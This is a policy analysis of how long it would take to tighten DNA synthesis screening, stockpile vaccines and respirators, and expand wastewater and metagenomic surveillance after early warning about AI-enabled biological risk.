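The 340 days would be harder to shorten because NIST has to write standards and test software, suppliers have to earn certification, and universities have to change how they buy DNA. More money and staff could speed up some of this. If an alarming test result came in tomorrow, funding NIST's work would probably do more good than writing another policy.

### Making it law for every supplier

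Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond publicly funded research. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, also backs it. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's existing powers. A narrower House bill, H.R. 10197, comes from the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan.

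Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credits its momentum to agreement between the parties on national security, backing from the industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. Major American suppliers want a law for the whole market, partly because companies that screen currently have to compete with companies that avoid the expense. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Hopkins still sees obstacles in congressional gridlock, the risk that companies gain too much influence over the rules, and the difficulty of keeping the rules up to date.

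Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. The merged law would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, regardless of who pays for the order. Commerce would have one year from enactment to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening software, including on AI-designed sequences.

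On an optimistic schedule, the law passes at the end of March 2027, Commerce takes the full year to write the rules, and suppliers then get the same 340 days as under NSTM-6. The requirement would take full effect in March 2029, 37 months after Cotton introduced his bill. If officials missed the deadline for the rules by 15 months, as they did with NSTM-6, it would take full effect in the middle of 2030.

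Congress could move faster in an emergency, and having the bill text ready should help. It could also set a shorter phase-in, since many large suppliers already screen orders. But two months' notice of a model's release would still cover only a small part of the process.

### Suppliers abroad

An American law would not stop someone from ordering from a supplier with no American business. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. These efforts could require more suppliers to screen, but turning guidance into an enforceable rule can take a long time, as the American experience shows.

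Hopkins thinks American rules could spread through trade more easily than through treaties. If foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell in the United States, many might apply the same checks to all their customers. This seems plausible for a large exporter, but a small supplier that sells only in its own country would not face that pressure.

China matters most for coverage because it has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers have to screen before the risk falls meaningfully, and that this works only if attackers can't tell which suppliers don't screen. If every supplier outside China screened and none inside did, coverage would be only about 66%. Some Chinese suppliers may already screen, and the number of companies is a poor measure of how much DNA each one sells.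 Even so, the world seems unlikely to reach 80% without China. ChinaTalk argues that Washington should raise the subject in its AI talks with Beijing, since screening would not burden either side much.

The timetable of Sentinel Bio, an organisation campaigning for tighter screening, suggests a lead time of years. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by 2030 it wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio wants faster progress, so its target date is more likely to be too early than too late.

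### Machines already in laboratories

Checks at commercial suppliers don't cover DNA that a laboratory makes on its own benchtop synthesiser. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 goes further and requires new machines to block any job that verified screening software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover the many machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them to. The lead time therefore depends partly on how quickly laboratories replace their equipment, and replacement could take far longer than the 340-day phase-in. A warning could persuade a government to pay for a buyback, though officials would first have to find the machines and their owners.

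### What a few months' notice could speed up

The benefit of advance notice is clearest for screening software. Fixing a specific weakness takes perhaps two weeks, so suppliers could finish before a model's release with only a month's notice. Without notice, they would probably still finish before an equally capable open-weight model appeared, but until they did, anyone who got around the original model's safeguards could exploit the weakness.

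Advance notice could matter even more for a broader repair that takes ten months. Suppose an open-weight model with the same capabilities arrives four months after the original, and an attacker then needs another five months to prepare. Suppliers that learn of the problem the day the original is released have nine months, one too few. With two months' notice before that release, they have eleven and finish in time. These figures are only illustrative.

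| Change | Likely lead time | Effect of one or two months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of one specific weakness | 1–2 weeks | Can be ready before the model's release |
| Broader repair, tested and offered to suppliers | 9–10 months | May decide whether it is ready in time |
| New condition on American research funding | 29 months for NSTM-6 | Too small to make it ready in time |
| Law for every supplier in the American market | About 3 years from the first bill, if all goes well | Negligible |
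| Screening by 80% of suppliers worldwide | 2030, on Sentinel Bio's goals | Negligible |

Suppliers could also tighten customer checks while a repair was under way, by asking for more evidence of a buyer's identity and purpose or sending more orders to human reviewers. Large suppliers already have the staff and procedures, so they could presumably start within weeks. The extra checks would cost money and delay legitimate research, so they suit a few risky months better than permanent use. They are probably the most underrated use of early notice, because they need no new software or law.

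The slower changes should also make later responses faster. Once NIST maintains the official list and tests the software, it should be able to respond to a new threat by updating a standard that every certified supplier must follow. That might take a few months instead of the 29 months NSTM-6 needed. A law would extend the same system to private customers. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that the world is not on track to have effective screening before high-risk AI models are widely available. If that is right, governments need to start these changes well before a test on any particular model gives them a reason to.

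## How long does it take to develop and stockpile medical countermeasures?

Screening won't stop every attempt, so health agencies also need vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. The time needed to supply these depends mostly on whether the product already exists. In normal times, the American government takes more than two and a half years to go from reviewing its stockpile to having the money for a purchase. In 2001 it planned to have enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population 13 months after signing the main contract. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost 11 months to go from a published genetic sequence to authorisation, and several more months to reach most adults in rich countries.

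### Buying a product that already exists

The Strategic National Stockpile is the American government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical supplies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of HHS, manages it.

Before buying anything, officials set a requirement, which says what the stockpile should hold and how much. The process starts outside the health department. The Department of Homeland Security decides which agents pose a material threat to the country, and HHS then works out which countermeasures people would need. GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how experts from several agencies then ranked the products. They scored each one on five criteria:

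- how critical it would be in an emergency
- how many threats it could be used against
- how well it works
- how easy and cheap it is to maintain
- how easily people can use it.

The whole review took about a year and guided purchases three years ahead, because the federal budget cycle begins that early. The 2016 review, for example, examined the stock held in March 2016. Officials finished it in May 2017, and its recommendations were for fiscal year 2019, which began in October 2018, 31 months after the date of the stock count. Congress can add to the delay. It passed the 2026 health budget about four months into the fiscal year, judging by the date of BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026).

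Officials sign contracts and wait for deliveries only after that. But most of the 31 months is procedure, which officials can override in an emergency. HHS committed $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief money to stockpile supplies in 2020 and 2021, mostly for ventilators and protective equipment. Officials can also buy without a current review. GAO found that when ASPR skipped the reviews for three years, it relied on old recommendations and direct instructions from its head. An official who took a warning about an AI model seriously could therefore change this year's purchases, if money were available.

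The stockpile usually has little money for new products. Stockpile officials told GAO that much of their budget had gone to replacing expired products, so buying something new may mean letting something else run out.

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, puts the cost of developing and stockpiling countermeasures at $66.9 billion over the five years to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026, it would cover only half of that and leave the stockpile $4.2 billion short. The agencies estimated their own needs without considering competing priorities, so these figures are probably high.

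Congress has since given the stockpile $1 billion for 2026, more than the $750 million the president proposed, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. If funding stayed at that level, the shortfall would be about $3.5 billion. The White House has asked for $938 million for 2027, although part of the cut comes from moving salaries to another budget line.

Products can also be lost for lack of funding. ASPR moved two products from its development programme into the stockpile in 2025 and expects to move up to 11 more by 2029. It warns that without more money, the country could lose products that have no commercial market. If the government later wanted one of them, it would have to restart production or even development.

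Stored products still have to reach patients. GAO reported in 2024 that states and other authorities were unsure how to request supplies and whom to ask during COVID-19 and the mpox outbreak, which caused delays. The 2027 budget request would eliminate the $240 million in Hospital Preparedness Program grants and the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers. A few weeks' advance notice could help even without new purchases, because officials could check request procedures and delivery plans.

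### Expanding production: smallpox vaccine in 2001

The United States stopped making smallpox vaccine in 1983 and had 15.4 million doses left at the time of the September 2001 terrorist attacks. Letters containing anthrax followed within weeks. In October, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson announced a plan to buy enough smallpox vaccine for every American, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Awards $428M Smallpox Vaccine Contract To Acambis-Baxter Joint Venture*.

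The government signed the main contract on 28 November. HHS's *Acambis/Baxter will produce 155 million doses by end of 2002* (2001) sets out where the vaccine was to come from:

| Source | Doses |
|---|---|
| Old stock, diluted to one-fifth strength | 77 million |
| An earlier contract with Acambis, enlarged and brought forward | 54 million |
| The new contract with Acambis and Baxter | 155 million |
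| Total | 286 million |

The new doses cost $2.76 each, or $428 million in all. The plan allowed 13 months from the contract to the final delivery, and a little over 15 months from the attacks.

That is fast, but the government had already hired Acambis in September 2000 to make 40 million doses by 2004, so the company had spent a year on the vaccine. Counting from that first contract, the plan took 27 months. Dilution provided more than 60 million extra doses without any manufacturing, although researchers first had to check that the diluted vaccine still worked. The contract was also a "rated order" (CDC, 2001), which gave it priority over the supplier's ordinary business.

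Acambis was still producing the vaccine in early 2003, when it won a contract to develop a safer one, according to Infection Control Today. The last doses therefore seem to have come later than planned. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not license the vaccine until 2007. Before that, the government could have used it in an emergency, but only as an experimental product.

A few months' notice could determine whether this kind of project finishes in time. With a diffusion lag of four to seven months and the six months of attacker preparation assumed earlier, a government that learned of the capability on release day would have 10 to 13 months, too few for a 15-month project. With two months' notice it would have 12 to 15 months, and would just be able to finish if the open-weight model took the full seven months to appear.

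However, Thompson knew which disease he was preparing for, and an official would rarely learn that from a test of an AI model. Ordering a vaccine against a disease that may never arrive is also risky, as it was in the swine flu programme of 1976.

### Developing a new one: COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 shows what companies and governments can do when money is almost unlimited and everyone knows the target. The table uses the fastest company at each step.

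| Step | Date | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| First volunteer receives a Moderna vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech begin large trials | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech announces its first efficacy results | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
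| The United States authorises it | 11 December 2020 | 335 |
| All American adults become eligible | 19 April 2021 | 464 |

Testing took up most of the time before authorisation. Nearly eight months passed between the first injection and the first efficacy results. Manufacturing added little delay because governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, it took four more months before there was enough supply to open vaccination to every American adult, and people in many poorer countries waited far longer.

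The companies also had two advantages they might not have against another new pathogen. Researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses, so they knew which part of the virus to target. The virus was also spreading so widely that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. That kind of trial is impossible when hardly anyone is catching the disease. The FDA can then accept evidence from animals, but developers first need good animal models, which also take time to create.

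Without these advantages, development usually takes years. The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, five years after the West African epidemic made the need for one urgent.

### Can the world do it in 100 days?

In June 2021, G7 leaders endorsed the 100 Days Mission. It aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat, according to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021). The first COVID-19 vaccine took more than three times as long to reach authorisation.

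The latest progress report, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), says the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on countermeasures fell again in 2024, and several rich countries made sharp cuts in 2025. The secretariat is most worried about drugs, which have few candidates in development and had the steepest cuts. For every type of countermeasure, most candidates stall after the first phase of human trials, according to the secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0*.

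An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola, soon tested the mission. On 17 May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency as the virus spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. Doctors had a licensed vaccine against the better-known Zaire species, but none against Bundibugyo. *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (Kelland and Geddes, 2026) reports that no Bundibugyo vaccine candidate had reached an advanced stage of development.

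The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines for epidemic diseases, offered about $62 million for three Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidates. Manufacturing Chemist's *CEPI fast-tracks three Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidates amid DRC outbreak* reports that CEPI gave Moderna the largest share and paid for doses at scale before the company had trial results. Oxford's candidate was the first to enter a human trial. Moderna vaccinated its first volunteer on 3 August, 78 days after the declaration, according to CEPI (2026). Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was first given to a volunteer 65 days after the virus's genetic sequence appeared.

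On 25 August, day 100 of the response, the Oxford and Moderna vaccines were both in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety and immune response. CEPI's *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026) says cases and deaths were still rising. Developers had some doses ready for larger trials, but no vaccine had been authorised.

In CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, an interviewee calls the speed of this work unprecedented but says the mission starts years before an outbreak, with research, manufacturing plans and regulatory work. The Bundibugyo candidates benefited from years of work on other Ebola viruses. For a new or altered pathogen, there might be less earlier research to build on.

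The American government similarly aims to have finished pandemic flu vaccine ready to distribute within 12 weeks after a pandemic is declared. Flu is the easiest case, since manufacturers already make a new version of the vaccine every year. Even so, ASPR estimates that preparing properly for pandemic flu would cost $15.65 billion over five years, more than for any other threat.

### The end of federal mRNA projects

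Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech developed their vaccines quickly partly because they used mRNA, which carries instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. A manufacturer can change the target by changing the instructions, while keeping much of the production process. This is useful to a government that doesn't know which pathogen it will face.

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of ASPR that pays companies to develop countermeasures. A few months earlier HHS had revoked a nearly $600 million contract for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

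HHS said mRNA vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Rosen reports in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* that scientists called the department's claims about safety and efficacy factually incorrect. Vaccine researcher Paul Offit warned that the cuts could leave the country vulnerable in future pandemics, according to AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025).

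The immediate loss is smaller than the number of projects suggests. Some projects were proposals that had never received an award, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). In other cases, HHS removed the mRNA work but kept the rest of the contract, and a few final-stage contracts continued. But HHS said it would start no new mRNA projects, so the loss will probably grow as existing work ends.

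Moderna kept its expertise, as its Ebola vaccine showed a year later. But the vaccine's first trial was in Canada, and CEPI paid for its development. In return, Moderna promised at least 500,000 doses for poorer countries if regulators license the vaccine. A government that doesn't help pay for development has less say over who gets the first doses.

Britain and the European Union have arranged vaccine manufacturing capacity in advance. In December 2022 Britain signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna that included a new factory, which opened in September 2025. It can make up to 100 million doses in a normal year and up to 250 million in a pandemic. In 2023 the EU signed contracts that reserve capacity at existing factories for up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency, at a cost of up to €160 million a year. Both arrangements remove much of the wait for manufacturing, but someone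 still has to design and test a vaccine before production can start. The British factory took almost three years, so Britain had to commit to it before any warning about a particular AI model.

### What to buy when nobody can name the pathogen

Officials who don't know which pathogen to prepare for could buy vaccines for several of the most worrying diseases, but they might still guess wrong, and even a close guess can be wrong. For example, a country that had stockpiled the licensed Ebola vaccine would have had the wrong vaccine for the Ebola outbreak caused by the Bundibugyo virus.

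Respirators, protective clothing, drugs that work against many microbes, and factories that can switch from one vaccine to another all avoid this problem. ASPR has moved in this direction, with products for multiple threats and for emerging infectious diseases making up about 65% of the spending it says the country needs.

Between 2015 and 2021, HHS committed nearly $5 billion outside its COVID-19 funds to stockpile purchases, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. This is unsurprising, since the process starts with a list of named threats. Products score higher on one of the five ranking criteria if they work against several threats, but officials could more easily act on a vague warning if they could also set a requirement without naming an agent.

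Broad-spectrum antibiotics, which work against many bacteria, already exist and a government can buy more of them, but drugs that work against many viruses are much scarcer. ASPR says these antivirals are "under-represented in the pipeline", so in most cases a warning could only lead to more research. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that the United States has closed its Antiviral Drug Discovery centres, which searched for such drugs. ASPR's July plan still lists the centres among the work it expects to support, so their future is unclear.

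### Respirators

Respirators are probably the easiest agent-agnostic measure to buy in response to a vague warning, because they are simple to make and need no clinical trials. They do little against diseases that don't spread through the air, and they protect only people who wear them properly.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, between January and March 2020, the American company 3M doubled its worldwide production of N95 respirators, the standard disposable type, to about 1.1 billion a year. It then expected to need up to another 12 months to double production again. The first increase was fast because 3M had spare capacity for emergencies, while the second needed new equipment.

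Demand grew much faster than that. Suppose a government wants to protect 10 million essential workers for 100 days with one disposable respirator a day. It needs a billion respirators, which is 11 months of 3M's entire output after the first doubling, and it would be competing for them with every other government and hospital. In a year without an outbreak, several manufacturers could fill the same order over a few months without setting off a rush to buy.

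In normal times an N95 costs about $1, so the disposable stock would cost about $1 billion. Reusable respirators, which have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, might cost $30 each, or $300 million for all 10 million workers, plus spare filters and training. Both totals are rough, but the difference makes reusable models attractive for a stockpile. Even so, buying them would take nearly a third of the stockpile's current annual budget.

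The government would also have to keep replacing the stock. Manufacturers usually give disposable respirators a shelf life of about five years, so those bought in 2020 and 2021 have been expiring. ASPR's summary of what the stockpile must replenish mentions antidotes, antimicrobials, flu antivirals and radiation treatments, but not respirators, though the list may be incomplete. A sensible first response to a warning would be to check how many usable respirators the country has left.

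Lead time also depends on where manufacturers are located. In an investigation titled *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*, the HHS inspector general told ASPR to reduce the risk of relying on foreign suppliers and last-minute deliveries. A country can cope with a slow foreign supplier if it orders early, but during an outbreak the supplier's government may have banned exports.

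### Will AI make countermeasures faster?

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says AI is already improving vaccine design and the search for new uses of existing drugs. CEPI is building an AI system called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, and MIT researchers have developed VaxSeer, which helps choose strains for flu vaccines. BARDA plans to fund AI tools that speed up development.

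However, design took up little of the time needed to develop the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days after scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI model that chose the sequence instantly would have saved two days out of almost 11 months.

AI could also save time elsewhere, for example by choosing doses to test, planning production or drafting documents for regulators. If it had halved both the 65 days before the first injection and the 133 days between that injection and the large trials, Britain could have authorised the vaccine 99 days sooner, on day 227. That would have saved many lives, but day 227 is still more than twice the 100-day target. The estimate is also optimistic, because researchers spent part of those 133 days waiting for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

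AI can't speed up the later steps as much. Researchers have to wait for enough trial participants to fall ill before they can tell whether a vaccine works. Factories have to fill and inspect every vial, and nurses have to give the injections. AI can help plan these steps, but it can't replace the physical work or make an immune response develop faster.

AI may help drug development more than vaccine development, because chemists can spend years looking for a molecule that works and is safe enough to test. An antiviral that worked against many viruses would be especially valuable, since a government could stockpile it before knowing which virus to expect. But if most drug candidates stall after phase 1, finding more won't help much unless someone pays for the later trials.

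### Which measures would benefit from notice

The table assumes that officials have the money, are willing to spend it, and get weeks or a few months of notice.

| Measure | Lead time | Would notice help? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking existing stocks and delivery plans | Weeks | Yes, even a few weeks |
| Buying respirators before a shortage | Probably a few months | Yes, especially if the order goes in before other buyers' |
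| Expanding respirator production | About 2 months for 3M's first doubling; up to 12 more for the second | Yes, several months would help most |
| Buying through the normal stockpile process | At least 31 months from review to funding | Very little, unless officials bypass the process |
| Expanding production of an existing vaccine | About 15 months planned for smallpox, with an earlier contract in place | Possibly decisive, but only if officials know the disease |
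| Developing a vaccine against a new pathogen | Almost 11 months to authorisation and 15 to general availability for COVID-19 | Hardly, because the work starts when scientists identify the pathogen |
| Building a standby vaccine factory | Almost 3 years in Britain | Very little |
| Developing a new broad-spectrum antiviral | Probably many years | Very little |

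## How long does it take to change disease surveillance?

Vaccines and respirators do the most good when officials find an outbreak while it is still small. A health agency can alert doctors within days and add a test for a known pathogen within weeks, but a national surveillance network takes years to build. The American government spent at least 13 years trying to replace its system for detecting airborne attacks.

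### Four changes, from days to years

The quickest change is a message telling doctors and laboratories what to look for. China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alerted doctors eight days later. The CDC could name a city and a set of symptoms. An alert based on a test of an AI model would usually include neither, so doctors would have little reason to treat patients differently.

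Adding a pathogen to existing tests takes weeks once someone knows what to test for. Most laboratories use PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. The FDA authorised the CDC's first COVID-19 test 24 days after scientists published the virus's sequence. Many state laboratories then found the kits unreliable and had no workable version until the end of February 2020, about seven weeks after the sequence's publication.

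Without a test in place, health officials can miss early signs of an outbreak. In Oregon, researchers later tested stored sewage and found measles virus in samples from about 10 weeks before the first reported cases of a 30-person outbreak, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. Colorado started testing its sewage for measles in May 2025 and got a positive result that August, about a week before doctors confirmed two cases.

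A new test can also miss some strains of the virus it targets. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* describes a Wisconsin case from February 2026 that sewage testing missed because the patient had a less common strain. Officials later released a corrected procedure, and the CDC's report on the episode came out in July.

Sequencing more samples at existing sites can take days to months. In September 2021 the CDC began a pilot that tested volunteers arriving at three American airports. When the Omicron variant appeared that November, the programme took only a few days to add a fourth airport and increase its median weekly participants from 535 to 1,434. It could expand this quickly because the partners running it already had staff, airport access and laboratory contracts. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025) report in *Leveraging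 a Strategic Public–Private Partnership* that the programme then identified two Omicron subvariants six weeks before anyone reported them globally. All three work for those partners, but the dates are easy to check.

Deeper sequencing of sewage takes longer. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now part of SecureBio, planned to spend a few months scaling up its work with a one-year grant of $3 million.

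New surveillance networks take years to build. The CDC launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020, and by early 2026 it covered more than 1,300 treatment plants. The airport programme needed almost three years to reach 10 airports. Britain launched a pilot called mSCAPE in January 2025 after about a year of development, according to UKHSA, the country's public health agency. It was quicker because it pools data from hospital laboratories that were already collecting samples and using metagenomic sequencing on them.

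### How sequencing finds a pathogen nobody expected

Metagenomic sequencing of sewage, which needs no list of targets, works roughly as follows:

1. Workers at a treatment plant collect incoming sewage, often over 24 hours, so that one sample represents a whole city.
2. A laboratory filters and spins the sample to concentrate the viruses. This helps only so much. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* notes that most genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and that most of the viruses there infect bacteria, not people.
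3. The laboratory breaks the genetic material into short fragments, and a machine reads millions or billions of them. Each result is called a read.
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags any that match a dangerous pathogen, look engineered or seem out of place.
5. Experts review the flagged reads. SecureBio (2026) says general-purpose AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80%.
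6. Officials take another sample and confirm the finding with a different method, such as a new PCR test, as *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends.

Untargeted sequencing also works on nasal swabs from travellers, but the American airport programme mostly uses a narrower method. According to *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026), its laboratories run PCR on pooled swabs, retest the individual samples from any positive pool, and sequence those that contain selected pathogens. This works well for finding new variants of known viruses, but to find an unknown virus, the programme would also have to sequence samples that test negative. *Strategies for effective pathogen agnostic biosurveillance* suggests adding untargeted sequencing to the programme.

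### What decides how early it works

Detection depends first on where the samples come from. A network can't detect an outbreak in a city it doesn't sample until someone carries the infection to a city it samples. Aircraft sewage is attractive partly because it covers travellers from many countries. In early results from SecureBio and its partners, it also contained a much larger share of human viruses than city sewage.

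Detection also depends on how much of the pathogen each infected person releases, or sheds, into the sample. Gut viruses are far easier to find in sewage than most respiratory ones, and the amount shed varies widely from person to person. In *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023) simulated a town where the number of people shedding the virus stayed constant, and the concentration in the sewage still varied. A single high or low reading is therefore weak evidence that the number of people shedding has changed.

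A health agency can buy more reads, or depth, more easily than it can buy more of anything else in sequencing. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, made the first quantitative estimate of how many reads an agency would need. They counted the reads from 11 human viruses in 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies, three American and one Danish, and estimated how many local people had each virus when the samples were taken. They combined the two in a statistical model to predict what fraction of reads would come from a virus at a given level of infection.

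Suppose a laboratory produces *n* reads a week, and a fraction *b* × *i* of them come from the virus when a share *i* of the population catches it that week. Over the whole outbreak, the laboratory collects about *n* × *b* × *C* reads of the virus, where *C* is the share of people infected so far. Grimm and colleagues counted the virus as detected after 100 reads, so detection happens when

*C* = 100 / (*n* × *b*)

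Sequencing ten times as many reads detects the outbreak when a tenth as many people have caught the virus. In the study's most favourable data for COVID-19, about one read in four million came from the virus in a week when 1% of people caught it. Detecting the virus by the time 1% of people had caught it would take about 430 million reads a week, and detecting it by 0.1% would take about 4.3 billion.

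The table gives the estimated yearly cost of monitoring one site. The ranges cover the different data sets, which varied enormously.

| Virus and method | Found at 1% infected | Found at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, a gut virus, with no target list | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with no target list | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
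| Like the COVID-19 virus, with a panel that picks out known respiratory viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The worst figures come from one data set in which the COVID-19 virus was extremely scarce. Differences among sewers and among laboratory methods probably explain much of the variation, so a badly chosen site or method could waste most of a surveillance budget. The panel in the last row is a set of molecular probes that pull matching genetic material out of the sample before sequencing. It makes detection far cheaper but may reduce sensitivity to viruses that aren't on it, which is a serious drawback when looking for a pathogen nobody has seen before.

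These estimates rest on little data, and sequencing has become cheaper. The Nucleic Acid Observatory put the price at under $1,000 per billion reads, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. At that price, going from 1% to 0.1% in the study's most favourable COVID-19 data would add about $200,000 a year to each site's sequencing costs. But the group also estimated that it would typically take three very large sequencing runs a week to find a virus that sheds like flu before about 2% of people had caught it. By that estimate, detection at 0.1% is still far from practical for some of the most important viruses.

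Turnaround, the time from collecting a sample to reporting the result, also matters. As of March 2026, the fastest turnaround at CASPER, a coalition that SecureBio formed with university laboratories and other groups, was seven days. CASPER sees a way to reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment. If infections double every five days, an outbreak grows 2.6-fold during a seven-day wait and 1.5-fold during a three-day one. Saving four days therefore helps about as much as buying 74% more reads.

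CASPER once found measles in a sewage system serving more than a million people when there was a single known case. SecureBio points out that this doesn't establish how sensitive CASPER is, because nobody has counted the cases it missed.

### What 17 days are worth

Suppose better coverage lets health officials detect an outbreak when 0.1% of people have been infected instead of 1%, and that infections double every 5 days. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so officials detect the outbreak about 17 days sooner. The gain would be about 7 days if infections doubled every 2 days, and about 33 days if they doubled every 10 days.

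In a city of one million, officials would start responding with 1,000 people infected instead of 10,000. If they then needed 10 days to bring in measures that stopped the spread completely, the outbreak would end at 4,000 infections instead of 40,000. No real measure works that well, but the tenfold difference would remain if officials responded equally well in both cases.

How early officials detect an outbreak could also determine which measures are possible. After the two measles cases in Colorado, officials traced 225 contacts and found five more cases. At the same rate, they would have to trace about 110,000 contacts for 1,000 infections, and more contacts than the city has people for 10,000 infections.

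The extra days help most with measures that are already in place. Officials could hand out stockpiled respirators, prepare hospitals and ask people to stay at home 17 days sooner. Scientists could also start on a vaccine 17 days sooner, but on the COVID-19 timetable it would still be almost 11 months away.

The example assumes that nobody notices the outbreak in any other way, but doctors often would. Suppose 1% of infected people need hospital treatment about 10 days after catching the disease. By the time 10,000 people in the city are infected, about 25 will have reached hospital, which may well be enough to make doctors suspicious. At 1,000 infections, only two or three will have. Sequencing that works at 1% could therefore add very little for a disease that quickly makes people seriously ill. It is more valuable for a disease that spreads for a long time before causing recognisable symptoms,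 the kind that most worries the Nucleic Acid Observatory.

Officials can also waste the time they gain from earlier detection. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a system that flags a possible new threat within 24 hours. It asks who would decide whether the signal is contamination, background noise or a pandemic, and who would have the authority to act. If settling those questions takes two and a half weeks, a city is no better off than with a less sensitive system. Agreeing on the answers beforehand costs little and requires no new equipment.

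### What the United States and Britain have now

The American sewage-monitoring network covers 147 million people, a little over two-fifths of the population, and mostly tests for known pathogens. The government put more than $500 million of COVID-19 relief money into it between 2021 and 2024, but Congress had not given it permanent funding by May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). The CDC was using up the remaining emergency money. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the network's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million, and most state programmes depend entirely on federal funds.

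In March 2026, senators from both parties introduced the PREDICT Act to expand the network, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. pledged to help advance the bill.

The airport programme had tested more than a million volunteers by January 2026, according to the CDC (2026). It reports PCR results in 24 to 48 hours and genetic sequences within 10 days. Since 2024 it has also tested some aircraft sewage for up to 66 viruses. A dozen experts told CBS News that the country was not ready for another large outbreak, and some thought the aircraft sewage testing, then at only four airports, was too limited.

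Britain has invested more in sequencing hospital samples than sewage. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (2025) will bring metagenomic sequencing to 30 hospital sites, where it can help patients as well as national surveillance. Work on sewage began with a £1.3 million development programme (UKHSA, 2025). The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, which covers the period to July 2026, calls metagenomic sequencing of both kinds of sample a pioneering approach. It also announces a national biosurveillance plan that includes faster work on defences against AI-assisted threats. The £100 million laboratory that ministers promised in October should add to these efforts.

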